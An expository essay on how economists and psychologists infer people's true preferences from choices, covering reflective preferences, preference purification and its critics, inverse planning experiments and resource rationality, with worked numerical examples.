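In most decisions, such as choosing a lunch or a pension, people pursue their own goals rather than one set by an experimenter's payments. Paying someone to pursue a different goal would reveal nothing about her own, but an experimenter can still ask whether she stands by her choice. On this approach, a choice is a mistake if she would reject it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. The choice she would then endorse shows her true preference, which we can call her *reflective preference*.

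The approach leaves the person as the judge of her own interests. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrules what the child wants, whereas a researcher who corrects an adult's mistake claims to be giving her what she already wants. That claim depends on the normative assumption that considered judgements have more authority than unconsidered ones, which most people accept in their own case. Behaviour alone can't establish this, because the answer she gives after reflection is also behaviour, and an observer who assumed nothing about people could treat her first answer as sincere and the revised one as a loss of nerve.

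### Savage changes his mind

A famous example concerns Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underlie modern expected utility theory. Under that theory, a consistent person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The French economist Maurice Allais had devised two pairs of gambles to challenge it. Savage set them out as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

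| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage did too when he first saw the problem. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

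u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.89 · u($500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices. The table also shows why Savage thought the pattern was wrong. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes. According to the *independence axiom*, they should therefore make no difference to the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical.

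*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how Savage resolved the conflict. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and found that he would not. He then reversed his choice between Gambles 3 and 4, and felt that he had "corrected an error". He had looked at the gambles in a different arrangement and thought about a principle he already accepted, but he had learned no new facts about them.

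### Whether other people accept the axioms

Savage wrote the axioms, so he had more reason than most people to side with them. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave college students Allais's problem and a similar one by Daniel Ellsberg, which involves bets on an urn whose mix of colours is partly unknown. They then gave the students written arguments for Savage's position and for Allais's, and let them choose again. Most of the students violated the axiom at first, and most still violated it after reading the arguments.

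These students stood by their choices after reflecting on them, but the choices may still not be their true preferences. A student may reject an axiom because they haven't understood it, or accept it because they are deferring to a confident argument. Slovic and Tversky suggested that people who understand the axiom better are more inclined to accept it. If so, an observer could learn which answer reflection favours by comparing people who understand a problem well with people who understand it less well.

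Keith Stanovich and Richard West took up this suggestion in the late 1990s. They gave students well-known reasoning problems and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and with how much they said they enjoyed thinking hard. In one problem, students read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but most students said it was. Those who avoided this error scored 82 points higher on the SAT on average. Stanovich and West also showed students arguments for the standard answer and for the rival answer, to see which way they changed their answers.

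On some problems about *base rates*, however, where one has to combine a piece of evidence with how common something is in general, the students with higher scores were no more likely to give the textbook answer. Stanovich and West took such cases as a reason to doubt that the textbook norm was right for the problem. Their method can therefore provide evidence against the experts' view as well as for it, which is a strength.

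It is less useful for finding out what a particular person wants. The Linda problem has a correct answer, which we can reasonably learn from people who are good at such problems, but the right choice between Gambles 1 and 2 depends on the chooser's own attitude to risk. Even if students with high SAT scores took more risks, a cautious student would not necessarily be mistaken about her own preferences. Clever students may also be better at guessing which answer the researcher approves of.

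Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck avoided this problem in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) by comparing each participant only with herself. They first described rules corresponding to six standard axioms and asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. If a participant endorsed a rule, the experimenters might use it to make a paid choice for her. The list also included rules that reversed the axioms, to catch people who would agree to anything.

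Participants endorsed the axioms about 85 percent of the time and the reversed rules far less often. They then chose between lotteries in questions designed so that their choices might break the rules they had endorsed. When this happened, the experimenters showed them the conflict, and participants could change their choices, withdraw the rule or leave the inconsistency alone. Many broke an axiom they had endorsed, and when they resolved the conflict, they more often changed their choices than withdrew the axiom.

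This is the best laboratory evidence that people regard some of their own violations as mistakes. It is stronger than the 1974 evidence because participants committed themselves to the axiom before they saw what it would require them to give up. But people can find a rule attractive before they notice what it forbids, and showing them an inconsistency on a screen encourages them to remove it. The axioms also do not determine which choice to change. Savage could have restored consistency by switching to Gamble 2 and keeping Gamble 4. Either revision would show that he had made a mistake, but the two imply opposite attitudes to risk.

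### Putting a price on mistakes

Economists use reflective preferences to measure how much people lose through their errors. They look for a setting where people are well informed, take the choices made there as the standard, and count any departure from that standard elsewhere as a loss.

Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft did this for sales tax in *Salience and Taxation* (2009). American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags showing the full price, including the local tax of 7.375 percent, for cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants at a supermarket in northern California. They compared sales of these products with sales of other products in the same shop and with sales at other shops. The tags reduced demand by about 8 percent.

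In a survey, the typical shopper correctly said whether tax applied for seven out of eight products. Shoppers seem to have known about the tax without taking it into account when they looked at the shelf. Based on how sales of these products changed with ordinary price changes, Chetty and his colleagues estimated that shoppers responded to a tax left off the tag as they would to a price increase 35 percent as large.

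We can use these figures to estimate how much shoppers lose when the price tag omits the tax. Suppose a product costs $10 before tax and $10.74 with tax, and the shop sells 100 units when the tag omits the tax and 92 when the tag includes it. Shoppers who see only the $10 behave as if the full price were about $10.26. The extra eight units therefore go to people who value them at between $10.26 and $10.74, or $10.50 on average if demand falls steadily with price. These people pay $10.74 for each unit, so they lose an average of about 24 cents a unit, or $1.92 for every 100 units sold.

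The calculation depends on its standard being right. If the new tags irritated shoppers, or made them think the products had become more expensive, then sales fell partly for reasons unrelated to the tax, and the figure of $1.92 is too high. Even so, this is an easy case for the approach, because the correction concerns a fact about the price, and people would rather pay less for the same thing. In a similar example, households fail to choose the cheapest of several complicated tariffs for identical electricity or gas. Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to call these choices mistakes, since the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the household thinks of them.

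Economists have extended the idea to cases where no such fact is available. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named the general project *preference purification* in 2012. Its aim is to work out what a person would have chosen if mistakes had not distorted her reasoning, and to judge policies by how well they satisfy those reconstructed preferences.

Infante and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer a person's beliefs from her bets by assuming that she prefers more money to less. If her beliefs do not match the actual frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin work out what she would have chosen with correct ones. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices people made when their attention or grasp of the facts was impaired, and rank two options only where the remaining choices agree.

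Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker (2001) imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about health risks, but some of the answers contradict each other. She fits *prospect theory* to them, a descriptive theory in which people give uneven weight to probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. She then resets the probability weights and the extra weight on losses to the values that expected utility theory requires, keeps the rest of the fitted model and uses the result to choose a treatment. This amounts to specifying the patient's planner and removing its biases, assuming that prospect theory describes the planner correctly and that the features removed are biases.

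### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues argue that this kind of purification assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that a faulty psychological shell prevents the agent from acting on them.

They begin with a well-known experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups faced the same options, since each student would leave with either a mug or cash. The median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being told that you already own a mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Both groups could see the mug and knew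 the prices, so they weren't missing a fact, like the tax, that would settle the question.

Infante and colleagues dispute the claim that a hidden preference settles the matter. They use a cafeteria example that Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous, in which people tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. Thaler and Sunstein propose that the manager arrange the food so that customers do better by their own judgement, meaning the judgement they would reach if nothing limited their attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control.

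Suppose an ordinary customer, Joe, takes the cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. Infante and colleagues ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. He knows everything about the effect of cake on his health and exactly how much he would enjoy it. If his reasons favoured one food, he would choose it wherever it stood, because he has the self-control to act on them. But his reasons may not rank health against pleasure precisely enough to decide between the two. He may then follow his inclination and take whichever is at the front, in which case his choice would still depend on the display, even without Joe's limitations. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following his inclination.

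This matters because the manager wanted to use Joe's true preference to decide on the display, which she can't do if that preference also depends on the display.

If a truly rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and stick to it. We would have no reason to think that Joe had held that ranking all along, and no way to discover it from his behaviour.

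Infante and colleagues also object to identifying the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, which many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later and mostly helps when automatic thinking gets into difficulty. This does not imply that reflective thinking could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences alone. They cite Kahneman's point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. An economist who explains only the irrational choices has assumed that people have underlying rational preferences.

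The same reasoning counts against the method for the unconscious patient. In prospect theory, people who make the Allais choices behave as if they had misjudged the probabilities. Yet if you tell someone that an outcome has a 1 percent chance and then ask her how likely it is, she will say 1 percent, so she has no false belief to correct. Infante and colleagues accept that the doctor may still want to adjust the patient's answers to fit a consistent model, because the doctor has to decide somehow. They call this *regularisation*, and compare it to assigning one home address to people with two so that they fit an economist's model of local unemployment. Doing so is convenient, but nobody would claim it reveals where those people really live.

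### Preferences made during the choice

Many psychologists hold that people often have no settled preference before somebody asks them for one, and work one out on the spot. The classic evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971). They offered people pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

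People often chose to play the safe bet over the long shot, but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price makes people start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little. If people were reporting an existing preference, the form of the question should not reverse their answer.

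Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, shows how a sensible person could end up with no stable ranking. Someone looking for a flat compares three that differ in size, length of commute and distance from nature:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She compares the flats two at a time and prefers the one with more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. She therefore prefers D to C, E to D and C to E, and could keep switching forever. Each of her desires may be perfectly clear, but she has no rule for trading a larger flat against a longer commute.

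In questioning the inner agent, Infante and colleagues doubt that any mental process could produce the consistent preferences that economists want to recover. The problem is different if preferences are constructed. Reflection may well produce consistent preferences then, but they may be new. When a participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revises her choices, she may be discovering what she wanted or deciding it on the spot, with the experimenter's display in front of her. Her revised choices alone cannot show which. A researcher who asks an AI system to reconsider its stated preferences faces the same uncertainty.

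People do not construct all of their preferences. In the anchoring experiment, arbitrary numbers changed the prices students offered, but nearly all the students still ranked the better wine above the worse one. People seem to already have some rankings and to improvise the amounts. Reflection is therefore more likely to uncover an existing preference when one option is plainly best for a person's purposes than when she has to weigh several purposes against one another.

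### What defenders of purification reply

Hausman agrees that nobody has a rational agent inside, but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it and regrets each binge soon afterwards, yet sometimes chooses cake over fruit. Her concern, knowledge and regret all support the claim that she would prefer fruit if she were rational. We can say this without a theory about a hidden process that produces her preferences.

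This answers the objection about psychology in cases like hers, and it explains why the approach is so plausible in everyday life. It does not help with Joe, who feels no regret either way. The example is persuasive because the woman's other attitudes all support the same conclusion about the cake. When someone's other attitudes conflict or leave the matter open, Hausman's method gives no answer.

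A more systematic defence uses the idea of *structural rationality*, developed by the philosopher John Broome among others. A person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, whether she got there by careful reasoning, by luck or because a friend pointed out a mismatch. For example, if she intends to stay healthy, believes this requires eating fruit and believes the choice is up to her, structural rationality requires her to intend to eat fruit too. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes satisfied every such requirement and otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones.

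This definition does not depend on any claim about mental processes, so it avoids the objection that we have no reason from psychology to believe in the inner agent. Thoma also considers it more plausible to treat purified preferences as ones that people should have than as ones already inside them. But it is then unclear why we should satisfy preferences that nobody actually has. Defenders can answer with a view that Hausman developed with Michael McPherson, that preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person and satisfying them does not itself make her better off. They are good evidence when they concern her own welfare and she is well informed and consistent. What she would prefer if her attitudes fitted together could then be useful evidence even though she does not prefer it now. However, researchers would have to rely on common opinions about what makes a life go well, whereas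 the approach began by leaving that judgement to the person.

Thoma's main objection is that a person may have several equally acceptable ways of becoming consistent. She grants for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is correct and that everybody ought to have precise, consistent preferences, but it does not follow that each person ought to have one particular set of preferences. Someone who makes the Allais choices can become consistent by switching to the bolder gamble in the first pair or to the more cautious one in the second. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about that person determines which switch better reflects their attitude to risk. Likewise, the person looking for a flat ought to stop cycling through the options, but she is not required to settle on D.

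This objection is stronger than the one about the inner agent, because it still applies if the defenders are right about every disputed point about rationality. Better data would not help either, if there is nothing further to find. Thoma gives two examples of how economists may fill the gap with their own values without noticing. Advocates of nudges tend to assume that people really want the healthier option, and the method for the unconscious patient builds in a neutral attitude to risk. As Thoma recognises, the objection applies only to people whose attitudes are unsettled. A shopper who overlooked a sales tax may have quite precise preferences.

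*Permissible preference purification* (2023) keeps the notion of a true preference but accepts that true preferences sometimes depend on context. It therefore drops the assumption that Infante and colleagues attack, that true preferences are the same in every context. It argues that economists should look for the source of each context effect before correcting it. Suppose that one customer takes the cake at the front because he failed to see the fruit, while another sees both, has no firm view and takes the cake because it is nearer. The manager has good reason to correct only the first choice. But the two customers behave identically, so the manager needs evidence about what each of them noticed and thought.

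In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) depart further from purification. They propose judging a situation by people's *self-determination*, which improves as they become aware of more of the contexts in which they might view a choice. For example, a mug owner would learn that she might have asked for less than half as much if she had thought of herself as choosing a mug instead of selling one, and could then make up her own mind. Robert Sugden goes further and values people's opportunity to choose as they like, whether or not their choices are consistent. Both proposals respect people whose preferences are unsettled by giving up the attempt to say what those people prefer, so they are of little use to an observer who has to act on someone's behalf.

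### An impossibility result

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, a working paper from 2022, has the subtitle "an impossibility result". It sets out four axioms about how a person's choices relate to her *normative preferences*, meaning those that determine her welfare. In the version that the same line of work reached with Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), the conditions are roughly these:

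- *Normative individualism*: one option can be better for her than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in all of them.
- *Choice context-independence*: she makes the same choices in every context.
- *Normative context-independence*: her normative preferences are the same in every context.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, her normative preferences match the choices she makes there.

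A context here is any feature of the situation that affects her choice but the economist considers irrelevant to her welfare, such as the position of the cake. Traditional economics assumes that choices do not vary with context. In that case, all four conditions can hold together, and an economist can infer her welfare from her choices.

Suppose that Joe chooses cake over fruit in one context and fruit over cake in another. If consumer sovereignty holds, cake is better for him in the first context and fruit is better in the second. His normative preferences then differ between contexts, which contradicts normative context-independence. An economist must therefore give up one of the two conditions. Economists who purify preferences give up consumer sovereignty, because they treat at least one of Joe's choices as a mistake. Normative individualism does not determine which choice is mistaken,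 because he chooses each food in only one context.

The argument is valid, but the result is narrower than its name suggests. It shows that if there is one context-free standard for choices to meet, choices that vary with context cannot all be right. It does not show that no such standard exists, or that nobody can identify a mistake. The working paper concludes only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices "might be impossible". An economist can still discard the choices people made without knowing the tax and use the rest. Bernheim and Rangel's method does something like this, and leaves options unranked where the remaining choices conflict. This is also one of two courses Thoma recommends when people's attitudes are unsettled. The other is to adopt a partly objective measure of welfare and admit it openly. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev similarly think economists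 should be explicit about the values they rely on when they decide what is good for someone whose choices are inconsistent.

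## Assuming rational or boundedly rational choice

Often an observer cannot pay people to pursue a known goal or ask them what they would want on reflection, but may still be willing to assume that they choose fairly well. Under that assumption, the observer can estimate any one of a person's goal, surroundings and actions from the other two. Very young children seem to do this. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes experiments in which infants of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move around obstacles. Given any two of the goal, movement and surroundings, the infants could infer the likely third.

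Psychologists use this assumption in *rational analysis* to derive behaviour from an assumed goal and environment. They also use it in *inverse planning*, where they assume a rule of choice and infer the goal from observed behaviour.

### Deriving behaviour from a goal

The psychologist John Anderson developed rational analysis around 1990. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), he proposed predicting people's behaviour from the statistics of their environment instead of from a theory of how the mind works. The researcher states what a mental system is for, models the environment it operates in, and assumes as little as possible about its computational limits. She then works out the best behaviour under those assumptions and compares it with experimental results. If the two disagree, she revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis.

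Anderson's book *The Adaptive Character of Thought* applies the method to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. Suppose the purpose of memory is to find useful facts without searching through everything a person has learned. A fact someone used this morning is more likely to be useful this afternoon than one they last used ten years ago, so an efficient memory would keep recent and often-used facts easy to retrieve and let the others fade. On this view, forgetting follows from the pattern of what people need to know, which researchers can measure without studying the brain.

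The method can also show that an apparent error is a sensible choice. In a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, people say which of four cards they would turn over to test an if-then rule. In an everyday version, the rule is that anyone who eats a certain mushroom gets a rash. Only someone who ate the mushroom and has no rash can refute it, so the logical choice is to check the people who ate it and the people without a rash. Most people given Wason's puzzle instead choose the cards that correspond to people who ate the mushroom and people with a rash. But if the mushroom and the rash are both rare, nearly everyone without a rash has never eaten the mushroom, so we would learn almost nothing from asking one of them and more from asking someone with a rash.

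Chater and Oaksford, in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, argue that rational analysis calls for thoroughly reinterpreting experiments that seem to show people reasoning badly. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, says that evidence that people treat the puzzles in these experiments as problems of probability has reshaped the psychology of reasoning. But the reinterpretation depends on the goal the researcher assumes people have. For example, when people choose cards to test a rule, the same choice is an error if they want to test the rule by strict logic and a good choice if they want to learn as much as possible from each card.

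### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse planning treats the goal as the unknown. The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. It comes from the assumed rule of choice, which is usually noisy rationality.

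Suppose a woman leaves her office for the bank or the bakery, both on the far side of a railway line. She can cross by a bridge or an underpass.

| Destination | By the bridge | By the underpass |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Bakery | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |

She takes the bridge. Let each minute of walking cost her one unit of value, and set β, which measures how reliably she chooses well, to 1. If she wants the bank, the probability that she takes the bridge is

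exp(−10) / [exp(−10) + exp(−12)] = 0.88.

If she wants the bakery, the bridge is a three-minute detour, and the same formula gives a probability of 0.05 that she takes it. An observer who began by thinking the two destinations equally likely should now think it 95 percent likely that she is going to the bank. If he knew that she visits the bakery nine times out of ten, the probability of the bank would be 67 percent. If the underpass were closed, he would learn nothing from her choice of the bridge, since she would have to take it either way.

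At the far end of the bridge, she turns towards the bakery. Suppose that a wrong turn there would add two minutes to her walk whichever place she wanted, so that she turns the right way with probability 0.88. If her goal has not changed, either she wanted the bank and turned the wrong way, with probability 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.105, or she wanted the bakery and took the detour, with probability 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.042. The observer should still think the bank more likely, at 72 percent, although she is now walking towards the bakery.

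Most people would say she has changed her mind. If the observer allows a one in four chance that she switched destinations on the bridge, the probability that she is heading to the bakery rises to 74 percent. How he interprets the detour depends on the kinds of goal he thought possible before she set out.

### Judging where a circle is going

Baker and colleagues tested whether people make inferences of this kind. They showed 16 people at MIT short animations of a circle moving through a maze. The researchers told them the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched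 an alien complete one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

The researchers compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that uses only the latest move. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, adjusted so that complicated models gain no unfair advantage.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
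|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning (0.96 against 0.97). Their ratings differed mainly in trials where the circle had walked past a gap that offered a short cut to one of the places. The circle's last few steps suited two goals equally well, so the simple rule rated them about equal. People rated the goal without the short cut nearly twice as likely as the other. They had evidently considered what the circle would have done if it had wanted something else, and this is better evidence for inverse planning than the small difference in overall results.

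The third experiment dealt with what Baker and colleagues call overfitting. If a man wanders a little on his way home, an observer can explain each deviation by adding an errand, and with enough errands can explain any path perfectly. Bayes' rule discourages this if more complicated goals have lower prior probabilities, because an extra errand then has to explain enough of the path to make up for the lower prior. Participants were similarly cautious, inferring a stop when the detour was large and becoming more confident when the circle passed through the same spot from several starting points.

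All these correlations measure agreement with what the participants thought, and the researchers had told them that the circles were pursuing goals. The results are good evidence that people interpret simple movements by assuming efficient action with some noise, but they do not show that this assumption gives the right answer about real people, whose errors are often systematic.

### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

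*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended inverse planning to people who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs. One example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes that people's mistakes are random would predict this person's behaviour well but conclude that they value smoking.

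They represented temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k measures impatience. Let k be 1 and each step be a day. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. But if the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, and she prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, she will change her mind and take the $100. Someone who discounted each day by the same fraction would never reverse her choice, because the ratio between the values of the two payments would stay the same as they approached.

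How she plans depends on whether she sees the reversal coming. A *naive* planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now. A *sophisticated* planner knows that her future self will be impatient about whatever is then close at hand. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the value of taking action a in state s at a delay of d is

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(a′; s′, d + 1),

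where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the planner expects to take there. The naive planner predicts a′ as if she would choose it at delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner predicts it at delay 0, which is the delay at which she really will choose. Both then act with some random error, as in noisy rationality.

Evans and colleagues set their planners in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. The short route to the café runs past the further doughnut shop. The example below uses illustrative values, with k equal to 1, doughnuts worth 10 and a café meal worth 18.

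| Destination | Minutes away | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 1.67 |
| Further doughnut shop | 6 | 1.43 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 2.00 |
| Café by the long route | 9 | 1.80 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route. Five minutes later she is one minute from the doughnuts and three from the café. The doughnuts are now worth 10/2 = 5 to her and the café 18/4 = 4.5, so she eats doughnuts. When she set out, she valued this option least of the four in the table.

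Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop for doughnuts on the short route, so she takes the long route to the café. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop. If the café were worth more than 20 to her, she could take the short route and correctly expect to walk past the doughnuts.

### One path, several preferences

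An observer who sees only Alice's walk has several explanations to choose from, and they disagree about what she likes.

| What the observer assumes | What the walk then suggests |
|---|---|
| She is naive and impatient | She prefers the café, though not by much |
| She doesn't know that the nearer doughnut shop is open | She prefers doughnuts |
| She is well informed and has no bias | She prefers the further shop's doughnuts to the nearer shop's |
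| She acts largely at random | Little about what she wants |

Beth's walk is ambiguous too. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have set out for the noodle shop, also on the long route, and found it closed. To handle such cases, Evans and colleagues gave a computer program a range of possible tastes, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of noise, and it calculated how probable each combination was, given the path. They could do this despite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because they considered only a few kinds of planner.

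They then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, and they knew that the walker was well informed. They rated four explanations on a three-point scale. Evans and colleagues report that, for Alice's walk, participants gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the doughnuts had tempted her, ahead of the explanations that she wanted variety, preferred doughnuts or found the café too far away. For Beth's walk, participants favoured the explanation that she was avoiding temptation.

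The second experiment removed this background, and 71 people wrote their own explanations. This time they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower, and the illustration shows why. Temptation explains Alice's path only if the café is worth between 15 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would resist. The evidence supports an explanation that works only in such a narrow range less than one that works for many possible tastes.

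In the third experiment, 50 people saw one person take three walks, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café by the long route. An observer who assumes that people make only random errors would infer a preference for doughnuts. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants picked the café as the walker's preference. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of error is seven percentage points, so participants may have been evenly divided. If each of the 50 gave a single either-or answer, the margin should be about twice as wide. An even split would still be notable, because the walker had chosen doughnuts twice as often. But this experiment is weaker evidence than the first that people correct for temptation when they infer a preference.

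### Counting the cost of thought

Hyperbolic discounting is only one bias, and modelling biases one at a time would take an observer a long time. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews the alternatives. Expected utility theory applies to any situation but predicts people's choices badly. The catalogue of biases that psychologists have compiled since the 1970s is more accurate, but rarely lets us predict which bias will dominate in a new situation. Machine learning can predict choices well if it has enough examples. In a 2015 competition with 90 example pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists beat standard machine learning methods. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. Such a network may still fail on kinds of problems it wasn't trained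 on.

*Resource rationality* is an attempt to keep the generality of expected utility theory while allowing for human limits. It assumes that people maximise expected utility subject to the costs and limits of their own thinking. A person uses whichever way of deciding, h, gives the highest value of

E[utility of the result of h] − cost of h.

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others have explained anchoring roughly as follows. Suppose a keyboard is worth $20 to someone, but she has just considered a price of $60. She starts from $60 and adjusts, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. If every dollar of error costs her a dollar and every adjustment costs $2 of effort, the first four adjustments are worth making, because they reduce the error by $20, $10, $5 and $2.50. The fifth would reduce it by only $1.25, so she stops at $22.50. If she had started from zero, she would have stopped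 after three adjustments, at $17.50. Her price depends on an irrelevant number, but in both cases she is right to stop, because another adjustment would cost more than it saved. If each adjustment cost $4, the prices would be $25 and $15, so this account predicts stronger anchoring in people who are tired or hurried.

The example does not explain why she starts from a number she knows to be arbitrary. It also produces a gap as large as the Sloan students' ($16 to $56) only if thinking takes a great deal of effort or adjustment is very slow. But it does change what an observer should infer, because stopping early is no longer a mistake from her own point of view, and it doesn't show a taste for high numbers either. Someone buying a keyboard for her, with time to think, should still use the value of $20, because the effort of thinking affects how she decides, not what she wants from a keyboard.

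The effort of thinking is hard to observe, though, like the effort of haggling in Vernon Smith's markets. If higher pay doesn't weaken anchoring, a defender of resource rationality can say that thinking must have taken more effort than anyone thought.

### Whether any behaviour can be made to look rational

In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that the evidence is weak at best for theories that minds and brains are close to optimal at many tasks. They concluded that these models are unfalsifiable because researchers can alter the prior beliefs, likelihoods and utility functions until the model matches the results. Their title compares such models to Kipling's stories about how animals got their features. Bowers and Davis also argued that many of the important constraints on a theory of the mind come from biology, evolution and the way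 the brain processes information, and have nothing to do with the best solution to the task.

*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* uses case studies to make a related criticism of how researchers select tasks and models. If researchers report the tasks on which people look rational, and choose a different model for each, a long list of successes may provide little evidence about people in general.

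Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis wrote in a rejoinder that it is not always clear what a Bayesian explanation adds to the statement that people perform nearly optimally.

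The maze experiments lend some support to both sides. Baker and colleagues found that a β of 2 best fitted people's judgements in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The best-fitting probability of a goal change was 0.25 in the first and 0.65 in the second, while in the third a different model, which allowed for stops on the way, fitted best. They explained each difference, but only after seeing the results, as Bowers and Davis would expect. For instance, the instructions in the second experiment said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led people to expect erratic movement. On the other hand, the model with one fixed goal clearly failed in the third experiment, where its correlation with people's predictions was −0.03. So a particular model can be shown to be wrong, even if the general approach cannot. The dispute therefore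 matters most when a researcher moves from one model to another and describes the whole series as evidence for rationality.

The most serious problem in inferring preferences is that one can choose the utilities after seeing the behaviour. The extreme case is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, which is paired with a reward for exactly the actions the agent takes. The remedy is to determine as many of the other quantities as possible from evidence that excludes the behaviour in question.

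The environment is the easiest to settle. Hahn notes that whether a mental short cut succeeds depends on the environment in which a person uses it, so the analysis has to describe that environment. A researcher who explains the choice of cards by the rarity of mushrooms and rashes can count both. She can also test the explanation using common mushrooms and rashes, since it predicts that participants will then take more interest in people without a rash.

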